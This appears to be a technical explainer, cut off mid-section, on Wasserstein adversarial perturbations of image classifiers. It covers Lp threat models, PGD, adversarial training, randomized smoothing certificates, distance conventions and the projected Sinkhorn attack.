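# Wasserstein adversarial perturbations of images and certified defense by smoothing in flow space

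## Adversarial examples, Lp norms and robustness certificates

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In a well-known example, a neural network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after faint noise is added, though a person still sees a panda. Researchers have to decide how large an alteration still counts as slight, and most measure it by comparing the two images pixel by pixel. The size of a Wasserstein adversarial perturbation is instead the amount of brightness that moves between pixels times the distance it moves. Researchers adapted the attacks and defenses for these perturbations from ones first built for the pixel-by-pixel case.

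An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed set. Usually a neural network scores every label, and the classifier returns the one with the highest score. Papers in this area often use the labelled image datasets MNIST (small greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes).

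Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for small changes to an image that raised a network's prediction error as much as possible, and found that a hardly perceptible change could cause a misclassification. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the vulnerability is not specific to one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed it to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, in which many tiny changes, one per pixel, can add up to a large change in the output. Other explanations exist, and the question is still open.

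### How large is a change?

Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, give the usual formal definition. For a classifier $f$ and a picture $x$, a second picture $x'$ is an adversarial example when

$$d(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne f(x),$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is a small number, the attacker's budget. The first condition fixes the threat model, meaning the set of changed inputs that an attacker is allowed to use. Researchers generally assume as well that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, because a defense that depends on secrecy is hard to evaluate.

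The distance $d$ is nearly always an Lp norm of the difference between the two pictures. For example, a picture might have three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. An attacker who sets every pixel to 0.5 changes the values by +0.3, −0.4 and 0.

- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5.
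- The L-infinity norm keeps only the largest change: 0.4.

The L1 and L2 norms are cases of one formula, $\|\delta\|_p = (|\delta_1|^p + \dots + |\delta_d|^p)^{1/p}$ for a change $\delta$ to $d$ pixel values, and L-infinity is its limit as $p$ grows. An L-infinity limit lets an attacker change every pixel a little at once, while an L1 limit fixes the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in one pixel or spread over thousands.

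The usual perturbation budgets are small. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, takes its models from a public leaderboard whose budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight steps. For L2, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps.

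Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe the Lp ball (all images within a given Lp distance of the original) as a proxy for visual similarity that gives a necessary but not a sufficient condition for robustness. A classifier that withstands every change inside the ball may still fail on other alterations.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

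To find an adversarial example, an attacker needs a direction to push in. The loss supplies it: this is the number that training tries to make small, and it is large when the network scores the correct label poorly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step along the signs of that list. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats a smaller step many times:

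$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a picture outside the allowed set with the nearest picture inside it. Each iteration takes a step to increase the loss, then projects the result back into the allowed set. The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss. Suppose the L-infinity budget is 0.10 and a step brings the total changes in the three-pixel picture to +0.12, −0.05 and +0.10. The projection cuts the first to +0.10 and leaves the others unchanged. In L2, it shrinks the whole change by a common factor until its length fits the budget. Both projections take almost no computation, which is one reason Lp norms are so popular. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) had to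 solve an optimization problem at every step to compute the projection for their threat model.

To test how close PGD comes to the worst picture in the allowed set, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better, although they conceded that a few isolated, much worse pictures might exist where PGD never reaches them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

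The same loop is the core of the best-known defense. Adversarial training runs PGD on each training picture and then updates the network's weights on the altered picture, with the correct label attached. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

with $S$ the set of allowed changes. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. Mądry and colleagues reported adversarial accuracy (the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack) of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Training is slower, since every picture now needs several extra passes through the network, and accuracy on unaltered pictures suffers.

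### Why researchers wanted proofs

Those percentages measure empirical robustness, meaning that no attack anyone tried succeeded on the remaining pictures. Such results have often failed to hold up. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference that had no proofs but were presented as robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient. A defense of this kind might pass the picture through a clean-up filter that has no usable slope, so PGD stalls even though the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues ran the filter as normal but treated it as returning its input unchanged when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work. With this and two related techniques,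 they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. They did not break the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Evaluations of defenses remained unreliable. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on 49 published defenses. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that in all but one case, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

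This record reflects an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues point out. One working attack refutes a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. Adversarial accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on a classifier's true robustness, and the next attack may lower that bound.

A certificate is a proof, for a particular input, that no change within a certain distance can alter the classifier's prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. That distance is the certified radius. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large.

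Some certificates come from the structure of the network. If the output of a two-class network can change by at most $K$ per unit of L2 distance, and the output at $x$ is $f(x)$ with the decision boundary at zero, then no change shorter than $|f(x)|/K$ can flip the answer. Estimates of $K$ are usually far too high unless the network is designed to keep them tight. Until recently this requirement kept such networks small, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained them with up to two billion parameters. The other main approach places no conditions on the network.

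### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one called the smoothed classifier. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of every copy, runs the base classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier.

A smoothed classifier resists small changes to a picture because they have little effect on the share of noisy copies that receive each label. Each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The noisy copies of the original picture form a cloud around that point, and the noisy copies of an attacker's altered picture form a cloud of the same shape, displaced by the alteration. If the displacement is small compared with the spread of the noise, the two clouds mostly overlap, so the share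 of copies that receive any given label cannot differ much between them. A label with 51% of the copies could lose its majority after a tiny displacement, but a label with 99% could lose it only after a much larger one.

Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far. They asked which base classifier, among all those that give the top label a share $p$ of the copies, would lose that majority soonest as the cloud moves. The answer is one whose boundary is a flat cut at right angles to the displacement. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and with all the remaining copies counted for a single rival label, this worst case gives an L2 certified radius of

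$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a share of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% certifies 1.16. At 50% the radius is zero.

The formula does not depend on the network's internals. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the model-agnostic property, and it is why smoothing reached ImageNet when other certificates could not. The base classifier must still label noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. More noise gives a larger radius for the same share, but it also removes detail that distinguishes one class from another, and training cannot fully make up for that loss. With $\sigma = 0.25$, they certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, and the smoothed classifier was 67% accurate without an attack. Reaching radius 3.0 required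 $\sigma = 1$, and the two figures fell to 12% and 44%.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies robustness within an L2 ball, and other noise distributions certify regions of other shapes. The survey by Anderson and colleagues lists several examples, including Laplace noise for L1 and a 2020 method by Levine and Feizi for the Wasserstein distance.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is statistical because nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network and it has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and put a cautious lower limit on $p$ into the formula, so that each certification had at most a 0.1% chance of stating too large a radius. When the sample shows no clear majority, the procedure abstains. The sample size also limits the radius, which is a little under $4\sigma$ even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.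 Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, with an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting an ImageNet label from 100 copies, without certifying a radius, took 0.15 seconds.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier, run once on a clean image, may be as fragile as before. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own smoothing method, which is unsuitable when someone needs the base model's exact outputs, for instance in a physics simulation.

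Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may amount to "security theater". Their main point is that a certified radius measures the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted label, not whether the current prediction is correct. A classifier that always returns the same class would be certified on every input. An image altered by an attacker can also be certified, which guarantees only that nearby images get the same wrong label. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the radius can avoid searching inside it. They respond to the argument that partial protection is still protection by saying that users who hear the word "guarantee" may drop their other precautions.

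The objection about wrong labels is serious for a deployed system, where nobody knows the true label. It matters much less on a benchmark, because certified accuracy counts only images that the classifier labels correctly. Cullen and colleagues also object that the proof holds only for the stated threat model, which is a limitation in both settings. A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in the others, but often a weak one. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.009. That is a little over two brightness steps, compared with the customary budget of eight. They also note that rotations and translations are unlikely to fall within an Lp threat model.

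### Sliding a picture by one pixel

An Lp norm compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other image, so it does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. For example, a row of one white pixel followed by two black ones has the values 1, 0, 0. Translating the white dot one place to the right gives 0, 1, 0. The changes are −1, +1 and 0, so the L1 norm of the difference is 2, the L2 norm is about 1.41 and the L-infinity norm is 1. Moving the dot two places gives the same three norms.

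Shifting a full-sized photograph by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes pixels along sharp edges by far more than eight steps. Wong and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a six-pixel image. Shifting it one pixel to the right is about as large a change as L-infinity can measure, while turning every pixel somewhat greyer is a small one, even though the greying amounts to moving brightness halfway across the image and the shift moves it only one pixel. Raising the L-infinity budget does not help, because allowing the white dot to move takes a budget of at least 1, which also allows every other image.

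## The Wasserstein threat model for images

The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as mass lying on the pixel grid and measures how much work it takes to rearrange one image into another. Work is mass times distance, so sliding the white dot one place takes 1 unit of work and sliding it two places takes 2. An older name, earth mover's distance, comes from shovelling a heap of soil into a new shape. In 2019, Wong and colleagues proposed a threat model based on the Wasserstein distance, in which the attacker may use any image within a set distance of the original.

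### Transport plans

To compare two images $x$ and $x'$, first divide each by the sum of its pixel values, so that both have a mass of 1. A transport plan $\Pi$ is a table with a row and a column for every pixel, and its entry $\Pi_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. A second table, $C$, holds the ground distance between each pair of pixels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, define the Wasserstein distance W1 as the cost of the cheapest plan:

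$$W_1(x,x') = \min_{\Pi}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij}=x'_j.$$

The condition $\Pi_{ij}\ge 0$ rules out negative shipments, which could otherwise reduce the transport cost. The row condition requires all the mass that starts on pixel $i$ to be sent somewhere, possibly to pixel $i$ itself. The column condition requires the mass that arrives at pixel $j$ to equal the new image's mass there. Mass that does not move appears on the diagonal of the table, where the distance is zero, so it adds nothing to the transport cost.

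Adding up all the rows gives the total mass of $x$, and adding up all the columns gives the total mass of $x'$. Both sums cover the same table, so a plan can exist only if the two images have equal mass. When they do, a plan always exists, because we can spread each pixel's mass over the whole grid in proportion to $x'$. This plan usually moves mass farther than necessary, so a different plan usually attains the minimum.

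The cost and the conditions are all linear in the entries of $\Pi$, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The difficulty is its size, since an MNIST digit has 784 pixels and its transport plan therefore has 614,656 entries. The 1 in W1 means that the cost is proportional to distance. The related W2 squares each distance and so penalises long moves more heavily.

### Short and long moves in a row of four pixels

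In a row of four pixels with masses 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, an attacker moves 0.1 from the first pixel either to its neighbour or to the last pixel.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | L1 change | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| Move to pixel 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Move to pixel 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In both cases one pixel loses 0.1 and another gains 0.1, so the L1 change is 0.2. W1 is three times as large for the long move because the same mass travels three places instead of one.

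For a single row, nobody has to search for the best plan. Levine and Feizi use a known identity that compares running totals:

$$W_1(x,x') = \sum_{i}\Big|\sum_{j\le i} x_j - \sum_{j\le i} x'_j\Big|.$$

You can see why by cutting the row between two pixels. If the part left of the cut has 0.1 more mass in the original than in the new image, at least 0.1 has to cross the cut, and each crossing is one step. In the long move, the running totals change from 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. They differ by 0.1 at each of the three cuts, for a total of 0.3.

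The optimal transport plan need not be unique. For example, 0.1 can move directly from pixel 1 to pixel 4, or each of the first three pixels can pass 0.1 to its right-hand neighbour. Both plans are optimal and produce the same image. The running-total formula does not apply on a two-dimensional grid, because mass can take many routes around any point.

Putting numbers on the six-pixel example of Wong and colleagues shows that one change to an image can be smaller than another in L-infinity but larger in W1. Suppose the three pixels on the left are white and the three on the right are black: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Shifting the picture one place to the right gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Two pixels go from one extreme to the other, so the L-infinity norm of the change is 1. All the mass has in effect moved one place, so W1 is also 1 after normalisation. Greying the original picture instead, to 0.6 on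 the left and 0.4 on the right, changes every pixel by 0.4, so the L-infinity norm is 0.4. But 40% of the mass has to travel three places, so W1 is 1.2.

The example depends on how strong the greying is. With 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, the greying has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and a W1 of 0.3, so the shift is the larger change by both measures. The shift is larger in W1 because it moves all of the mass, although only by one pixel.

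### Conventions that change the numbers

Researchers quote Wasserstein radii in several different units, and some of the differences are large enough to spoil a comparison.

The Wasserstein distance between images depends on the ground distance chosen between pixels. From a pixel to its diagonal neighbour, the L1 ground distance is 2, because it counts steps along the grid, while the straight-line L2 distance is about 1.41. The two agree along rows and columns and never differ by more than a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Wong and colleagues use L2, as do Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*. Levine and Feizi's proof uses L1, so they divide every radius by $\sqrt{2}$ to compare their certificates with L2 attacks. For example, if the proof covers every change with an L1-based W1 of up to 0.0141, it also covers every change with an L2-based W1 of up to 0.01,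 because the L1 figure is at most 1.41 times as large. Their published radii already include this division.

The second choice is whether mass in a colour image can move between the red, green and blue channels. In all of these papers, it must stay within its own channel, so brightness cannot move from a red value to a green value, even at the same pixel. A tint that lowers the total amount of red is therefore outside the threat model at any radius.

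The convention that causes the most trouble is what to divide by. Wong and colleagues, like Levine and Feizi, divide a colour image by the sum of all its values in all three channels. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, divide each channel by its own sum, compute three distances and add them. Write $d_K$ for the distance in channel $K$ when that channel alone has mass 1, and $s_K$ for the share of the whole image's mass that the channel holds. Then

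$$W_{\text{whole image}} = \sum_K s_K\, d_K, \qquad W_{\text{per channel}} = \sum_K d_K.$$

Levine and Feizi derive the left-hand formula in an appendix. It is a weighted average of the three channel distances, while the right-hand formula is their sum. Shifting a photograph one pixel sideways gives $d_K = 1$ in every channel, so the total distance is 1 by the left-hand formula and 3 by the right-hand one. The ratio is not always 3. If blue holds half of an image's mass and an attacker moves 1% of the blue by one pixel, the distances are 0.005 and 0.01, a ratio of 2.

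Wu and colleagues compute W1 on the raw pixel values, without normalising, and set the budget to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the image's pixel values. This is equivalent to a whole-image radius of $\epsilon$. In their accuracy tables, Hu and colleagues multiply the radius by the number of pixels in the image. The conversions below follow from these definitions by arithmetic.

| Reported quantity | Where it appears | To get whole-image W1 with L2 ground distance |
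|---|---|---|
| Whole-image W1, L2 ground distance | Wong and colleagues; published radii of Levine and Feizi; $\epsilon$ of Wu and colleagues | No change |
| Whole-image W1, L1 ground distance | Proof of Levine and Feizi | Divide a certified radius by 1.41 |
| Raw W1 on unnormalised pixels | Budget $\delta$ of Wu and colleagues | Divide by the sum of all pixel values |
| Sum of three per-channel distances | Definition of Hu and colleagues | Divide by 3 if the channels have equal mass or equal distances; otherwise weight each by its share |
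| Radius times pixel count | Accuracy tables of Hu and colleagues | Divide by the pixel count (784 for MNIST), then convert colour images as in the row above |

For greyscale images like those of MNIST, the two ways of normalising are identical.

A normalised radius is a proportion, so the amount of brightness an attacker can move depends on the image. Suppose the pixel values of a digit, on a scale from 0 to 1, add up to 100. A radius of 0.01 then lets the attacker move one unit of brightness, the full value of a white pixel, by one pixel. In a colour photograph whose values add up to 1,500, the same radius lets the attacker move 15 units by one pixel. Equal radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 can therefore allow different absolute changes.

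### The brightness flaw

Dividing an image by its total also removes its overall brightness, so two images that differ only in brightness become identical and the distance between them is zero. Hu and colleagues pointed out that, under Wong and colleagues' definition, an attacker can therefore dim a picture by any amount without increasing the distance. When they divided every image in the MNIST test set by 30, the model that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained to withstand Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them.

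Dividing an image by 30 makes it nearly black, with white pixels falling from 255 to between 8 and 9. The model did little better on these images than a classifier that always gives the same digit, which would be wrong on about 90% of MNIST. It is debatable whether a network should be expected to read such images. Hu and colleagues also show a digit that the model misclassifies at a third of its original brightness, which is harder to excuse. In any case, the result mainly shows a flaw in the definition, because no sensible measure of small changes would assign a distance of zero to an image that has almost vanished.

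The flaw did not affect Wong and colleagues' attacks, because their code rescales each perturbed image to the total of the original, which undoes any dimming. Dimming also has no effect on a classifier that normalises its input, and in Levine and Feizi's formal set-up the classifier receives images whose pixel values already sum to 1.

Hu and colleagues repaired the definition by writing the missing conditions into it. For an image $x$ and a radius $\epsilon$, the allowed set is

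$$\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)=\{x' : W_1(x,x')\le\epsilon,\ \ \|x'\|_1=\|x\|_1,\ \ 0\le x'\le 1\}.$$

They state it for general Wp, but only W1 matters here. The middle condition keeps the total mass the same, which rules out dimming. The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. This limits the attacker, because a pixel that is already white cannot receive any mass until some of its own has left.

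Under an Lp threat model, an attacker can clip pixels to the valid range and stay within the budget. Wu and colleagues explain that clipping fails for W1 because it changes the image's total mass. Clipping a pixel from 1.3 to 1 removes 0.3 of mass, so the two images no longer have equal totals and the distance between them is undefined. Several early attacks clipped anyway, which limits how far their results can be trusted.

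Read literally, the repaired definition leaves a gap for colour images, because it fixes the total over all three channels together while the distance normalises each channel separately. An attacker could scale the red channel down and the blue channel up, keeping the combined total fixed and every pixel at most 1, without increasing the distance. Levine and Feizi avoid this in their theorem for colour images by requiring each channel to keep its own total, which is the safer definition to use.

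### Do small Wasserstein distances match natural changes?

The main argument for this threat model is that it suits the way images change in the world. Wu and colleagues give the usual version, which is that a slight translation or rotation usually causes a small change in Wasserstein distance but may cause a drastic one in an Lp norm. Hu and colleagues measured such changes by applying fixed translations, rotations and Gaussian blurs to every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaging the resulting distances.

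Translating MNIST digits by 5%, 10% and 20% of the image width gives W1 distances of 1.0, 2.2 and 4.2, roughly in proportion to the movement. The L2 distance only doubles over the same range, from 5.2 to 10.3. Once the strokes of a digit no longer overlap their old positions, moving them further adds little to an Lp norm.

The problem is that these costs are large in absolute terms. A cost of 1.0 is equivalent to moving the entire mass of the image by one pixel. A pure one-pixel shift cannot cost less, because it moves the image's centre of mass by one pixel. Wu and colleagues cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from about 95% to 3.4% at a radius of only 0.005. The smallest CIFAR-10 changes that Hu and colleagues measured, a five-degree rotation and a blur three pixels wide, cost 0.8 each, or 160 times that radius. (This comparison assumes that their CIFAR-10 costs are per image and not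 sums over three channels. They do not say so, but a translation of 5%, or 1.6 pixels, costs only 1.0 in their table, which is too little for a sum.) So a natural change can be small in Wasserstein terms compared with other ways of moving the whole picture and still lie far outside any radius at which an undefended network remains accurate.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether training against Wasserstein attacks helps with these changes anyway. They adversarially trained one model per dataset with their own stronger attack and compared it with an ordinary model. The table gives their W1 costs and accuracies for the mildest and strongest version of each change, with blur widths in pixels.

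| Change | W1 cost | Ordinary model (%) | Wasserstein-trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unchanged | 0 | 98.9 | 92.8 |
| Translation, 5% | 1.0 | 97.8 | 91.2 |
| Translation, 20% | 4.2 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| Rotation, 5° | 0.5 | 98.5 | 91.0 |
| Rotation, 20° | 1.5 | 91.9 | 79.1 |
| Blur, 3 | 0.3 | 98.6 | 88.0 |
| Blur, 7 | 1.6 | 62.4 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 0 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Translation, 5% | 1.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
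| Translation, 20% | 3.7 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation, 5° | 0.8 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| Rotation, 20° | 2.8 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, 3 | 0.8 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, 7 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the training helped only against blur on CIFAR-10, where it nearly doubled accuracy under the mildest blur. This slightly understates the benefit, because the trained model also did better on CIFAR-10 images rotated by 20 degrees. Its accuracy on unchanged images is about ten points lower than the ordinary model's, but the rotation reduces it by 14 points, compared with 31 for the ordinary model. On MNIST, the trained model loses more accuracy than the ordinary one to rotation and to mild blur. CIFAR-10 translations are a weak test because they barely reduce the ordinary model's accuracy.

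### Why the training did not carry over

Hu and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that adversarial training does not yet protect a model out to a large enough radius, so a better defense should eventually cover natural changes too. Their attack results support this. The adversarially trained MNIST model kept 67% accuracy at a radius of about 0.26, 41% at about 0.51 and 14% at about 1.02 (the radii are their figures divided by 784, the number of pixels). A model that fails at 1.02 has no general protection against changes at a Wasserstein distance of 1.0.

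The same model, however, classified 91% of digits correctly after a 5% translation, which is a Wasserstein distance of 1.0 on average. The worst change that the attack could find at roughly the same distance left 14% accuracy. This gap fits the second explanation, that the Wasserstein ball contains far too much. Hu and colleagues place threat models on a spectrum from narrow families, such as translations and rotations, to broad sets, such as the Wasserstein ball. A developer can handle the narrow families by adding shifted and rotated copies to the training data. Broad sets are harder to defend against but do not require anyone to know in advance which changes will occur. A defense against the whole Wasserstein ball has to deal mostly with changes that never happen naturally.

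Researchers disagree about what those changes look like. Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the original image, which suggested that the threat model favours changes tied to image content. Wu and colleagues argue that the outlines came from the algorithm. Wong and colleagues had made the computation manageable by adding entropic regularisation, a term that favours plans that spread mass evenly. When this term is large, every pixel shares its mass with its neighbours. In flat regions these exchanges cancel out, but at an edge more mass flows from the bright side to the dark side than comes back, so the perturbation traces the edge. When Wu and colleagues used little or no regularisation, their perturbations were sparse, changing only a few pixels. When they increased it, the outlines returned. This is good evidence that the most damaging changes at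 a small radius do not resemble a shift or a blur.

Hu and colleagues suggest narrowing the threat model with a smoothness constraint. Translations, rotations and blurs all move mass in an orderly way, in one direction or outwards from a point, and an attack does not have to. One way to express this is to limit the variance of the movement:

$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,\|p_j-p_i\|^2-\Big\|\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,(p_j-p_i)\Big\|^2,$$

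where $p_i$ is the position of pixel $i$. The first term is the average squared distance that mass travels, and the second is the squared length of the average movement. If everything moves three pixels to the right, both terms are 9 and the variance is zero, so a translation is free however far it goes.

They did not test this, and they name the constraint's lack of convexity as an obstacle. Existing projection methods rely on convexity, which means that a mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed. Moving all the mass one pixel left has zero variance, and so does moving it all one pixel right, but an equal mixture of the two plans has a variance of 1.

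The formula also favours translations over rotations and blurs, though it was meant to admit all three. A rotation moves opposite sides of the image in opposite directions, and a blur spreads mass in every direction. In both cases the average movement is close to zero and the variance is high, so the constraint penalises them. It also does little against sparse attacks, because moving 1% of the mass by one pixel gives a variance of just under 0.01, wherever the attacker takes that mass from. A constraint on how much neighbouring pixels differ in their movement would come closer to what Hu and colleagues describe.

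Their other, simpler proposal is to smooth the gradient with a low-pass filter before each attack step, so that the attack ignores fine detail. Whether this produces more natural changes is an open question. They also warn about the common shortcut of moving each pixel's mass only within a 5-by-5 neighbourhood, which Wong and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, used to save computation. Such an attack can never translate a picture by more than two pixels, whatever its budget.

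### Wasserstein distance between datasets

Wasserstein distributional robustness, the subject of a larger body of research, is a different problem. There, the mass is probability over whole images, and transport changes one image into another. The ground distance is a distance between images, often an Lp norm, and the budget limits how far the entire data distribution may move.

In *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) explicitly distinguish shifts in a data distribution from Wasserstein perturbations of individual images. The paper is easy to confuse with work on the image-level model, since Levine and Feizi are among its authors and its method also adds random noise to inputs. Its guarantee covers average accuracy over a dataset, not the prediction for any particular image. If the distribution moves by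 at most $\epsilon$ in L2 terms and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, accuracy falls by no more than $\mathrm{erf}(\epsilon/2\sqrt{2}\sigma)$, where erf is the error function. A shift of half a standard deviation therefore lowers accuracy by at most about 20 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues also replace the Lp norm with distances based on colour, hue, or brightness and saturation, which lets them certify changes that the image-level model excludes.

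Because the budget is an average, an attacker can distribute it unevenly. With 100 test images and an average L2 budget of 0.1, they could leave 80 images alone and change the other 20 by 0.5 each. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, build attacks that use this uneven distribution. They search for nearby misclassified versions of each image, then optimize how to divide the budget among them. They may also split the weight of one image between several altered versions. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, train networks against a threat of this type, with L-infinity distance between images and a W2 budget of 8/255. In W2 the budget limits the root mean square of the changes, so an attacker could alter a quarter of the images by 16/255 and leave the rest untouched. Bai and colleagues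 note that the familiar rule that no image may change by more than a fixed amount is the special case W-infinity.

None of these radii can be converted into the units of the image-level model. Under the distances that Le and colleagues and Bai and colleagues use, an image is equally far from the original whether a white dot moves by one pixel or by ten.

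## How Wasserstein attacks are computed

An attacker confined to a Wasserstein ball can still use PGD. The gradient step takes no more computation than it does for an Lp norm, but the projection is much harder, and the published attacks differ mainly in how they handle it.

### Why the projection is hard

For L-infinity, projecting an image means trimming each pixel separately. For W1, an attacker has to solve a linear program merely to check whether an image lies inside the ball, because the distance is itself the result of a minimisation over transport plans. Finding the nearest image inside the ball is harder still. If $x$ is the original image and $w$ is the image after the gradient step, the projection is the image $z$ that solves

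$$\min_{z,\ \Pi\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\epsilon.$$

The first two conditions come from the definition of W1, and the third is the attacker's budget. An image with $n$ pixel values has $n$ unknowns in $z$ and $n^2$ in the plan. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, so a full plan would have more than 22 billion entries and take about 90 gigabytes. General-purpose solvers can find the exact projection for small images, but they are far too slow for PGD, which needs a new projection at every step for every image.

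### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues made the projection affordable by solving a slightly different problem. They added an entropy term to the objective, which becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-z\|_2^2+\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}.$$

The second sum is lowest when each pixel spreads its mass evenly, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much the first term counts against it. In return for this distortion, the problem has a single best plan, and the plan has a simple form. To find it, the method attaches a variable to each condition: $\alpha_i$ for the mass that leaves pixel $i$, $\beta_j$ for the mass that arrives at pixel $j$, and one number $\psi$ for the budget. These are called dual variables and work like prices. In terms of them, the solution is

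$$\Pi_{ij}=e^{\alpha_i}\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j},\qquad z_j=w_j-\beta_j/\lambda.$$

In the middle factor, $\psi$ sets how strongly distance is penalized. When $\psi$ is 3, for example, each extra pixel of distance divides that factor by about 20.

The algorithm starts from a guess and repeats three updates. Each update finds or approaches the best values for one set of variables while keeping the others fixed.

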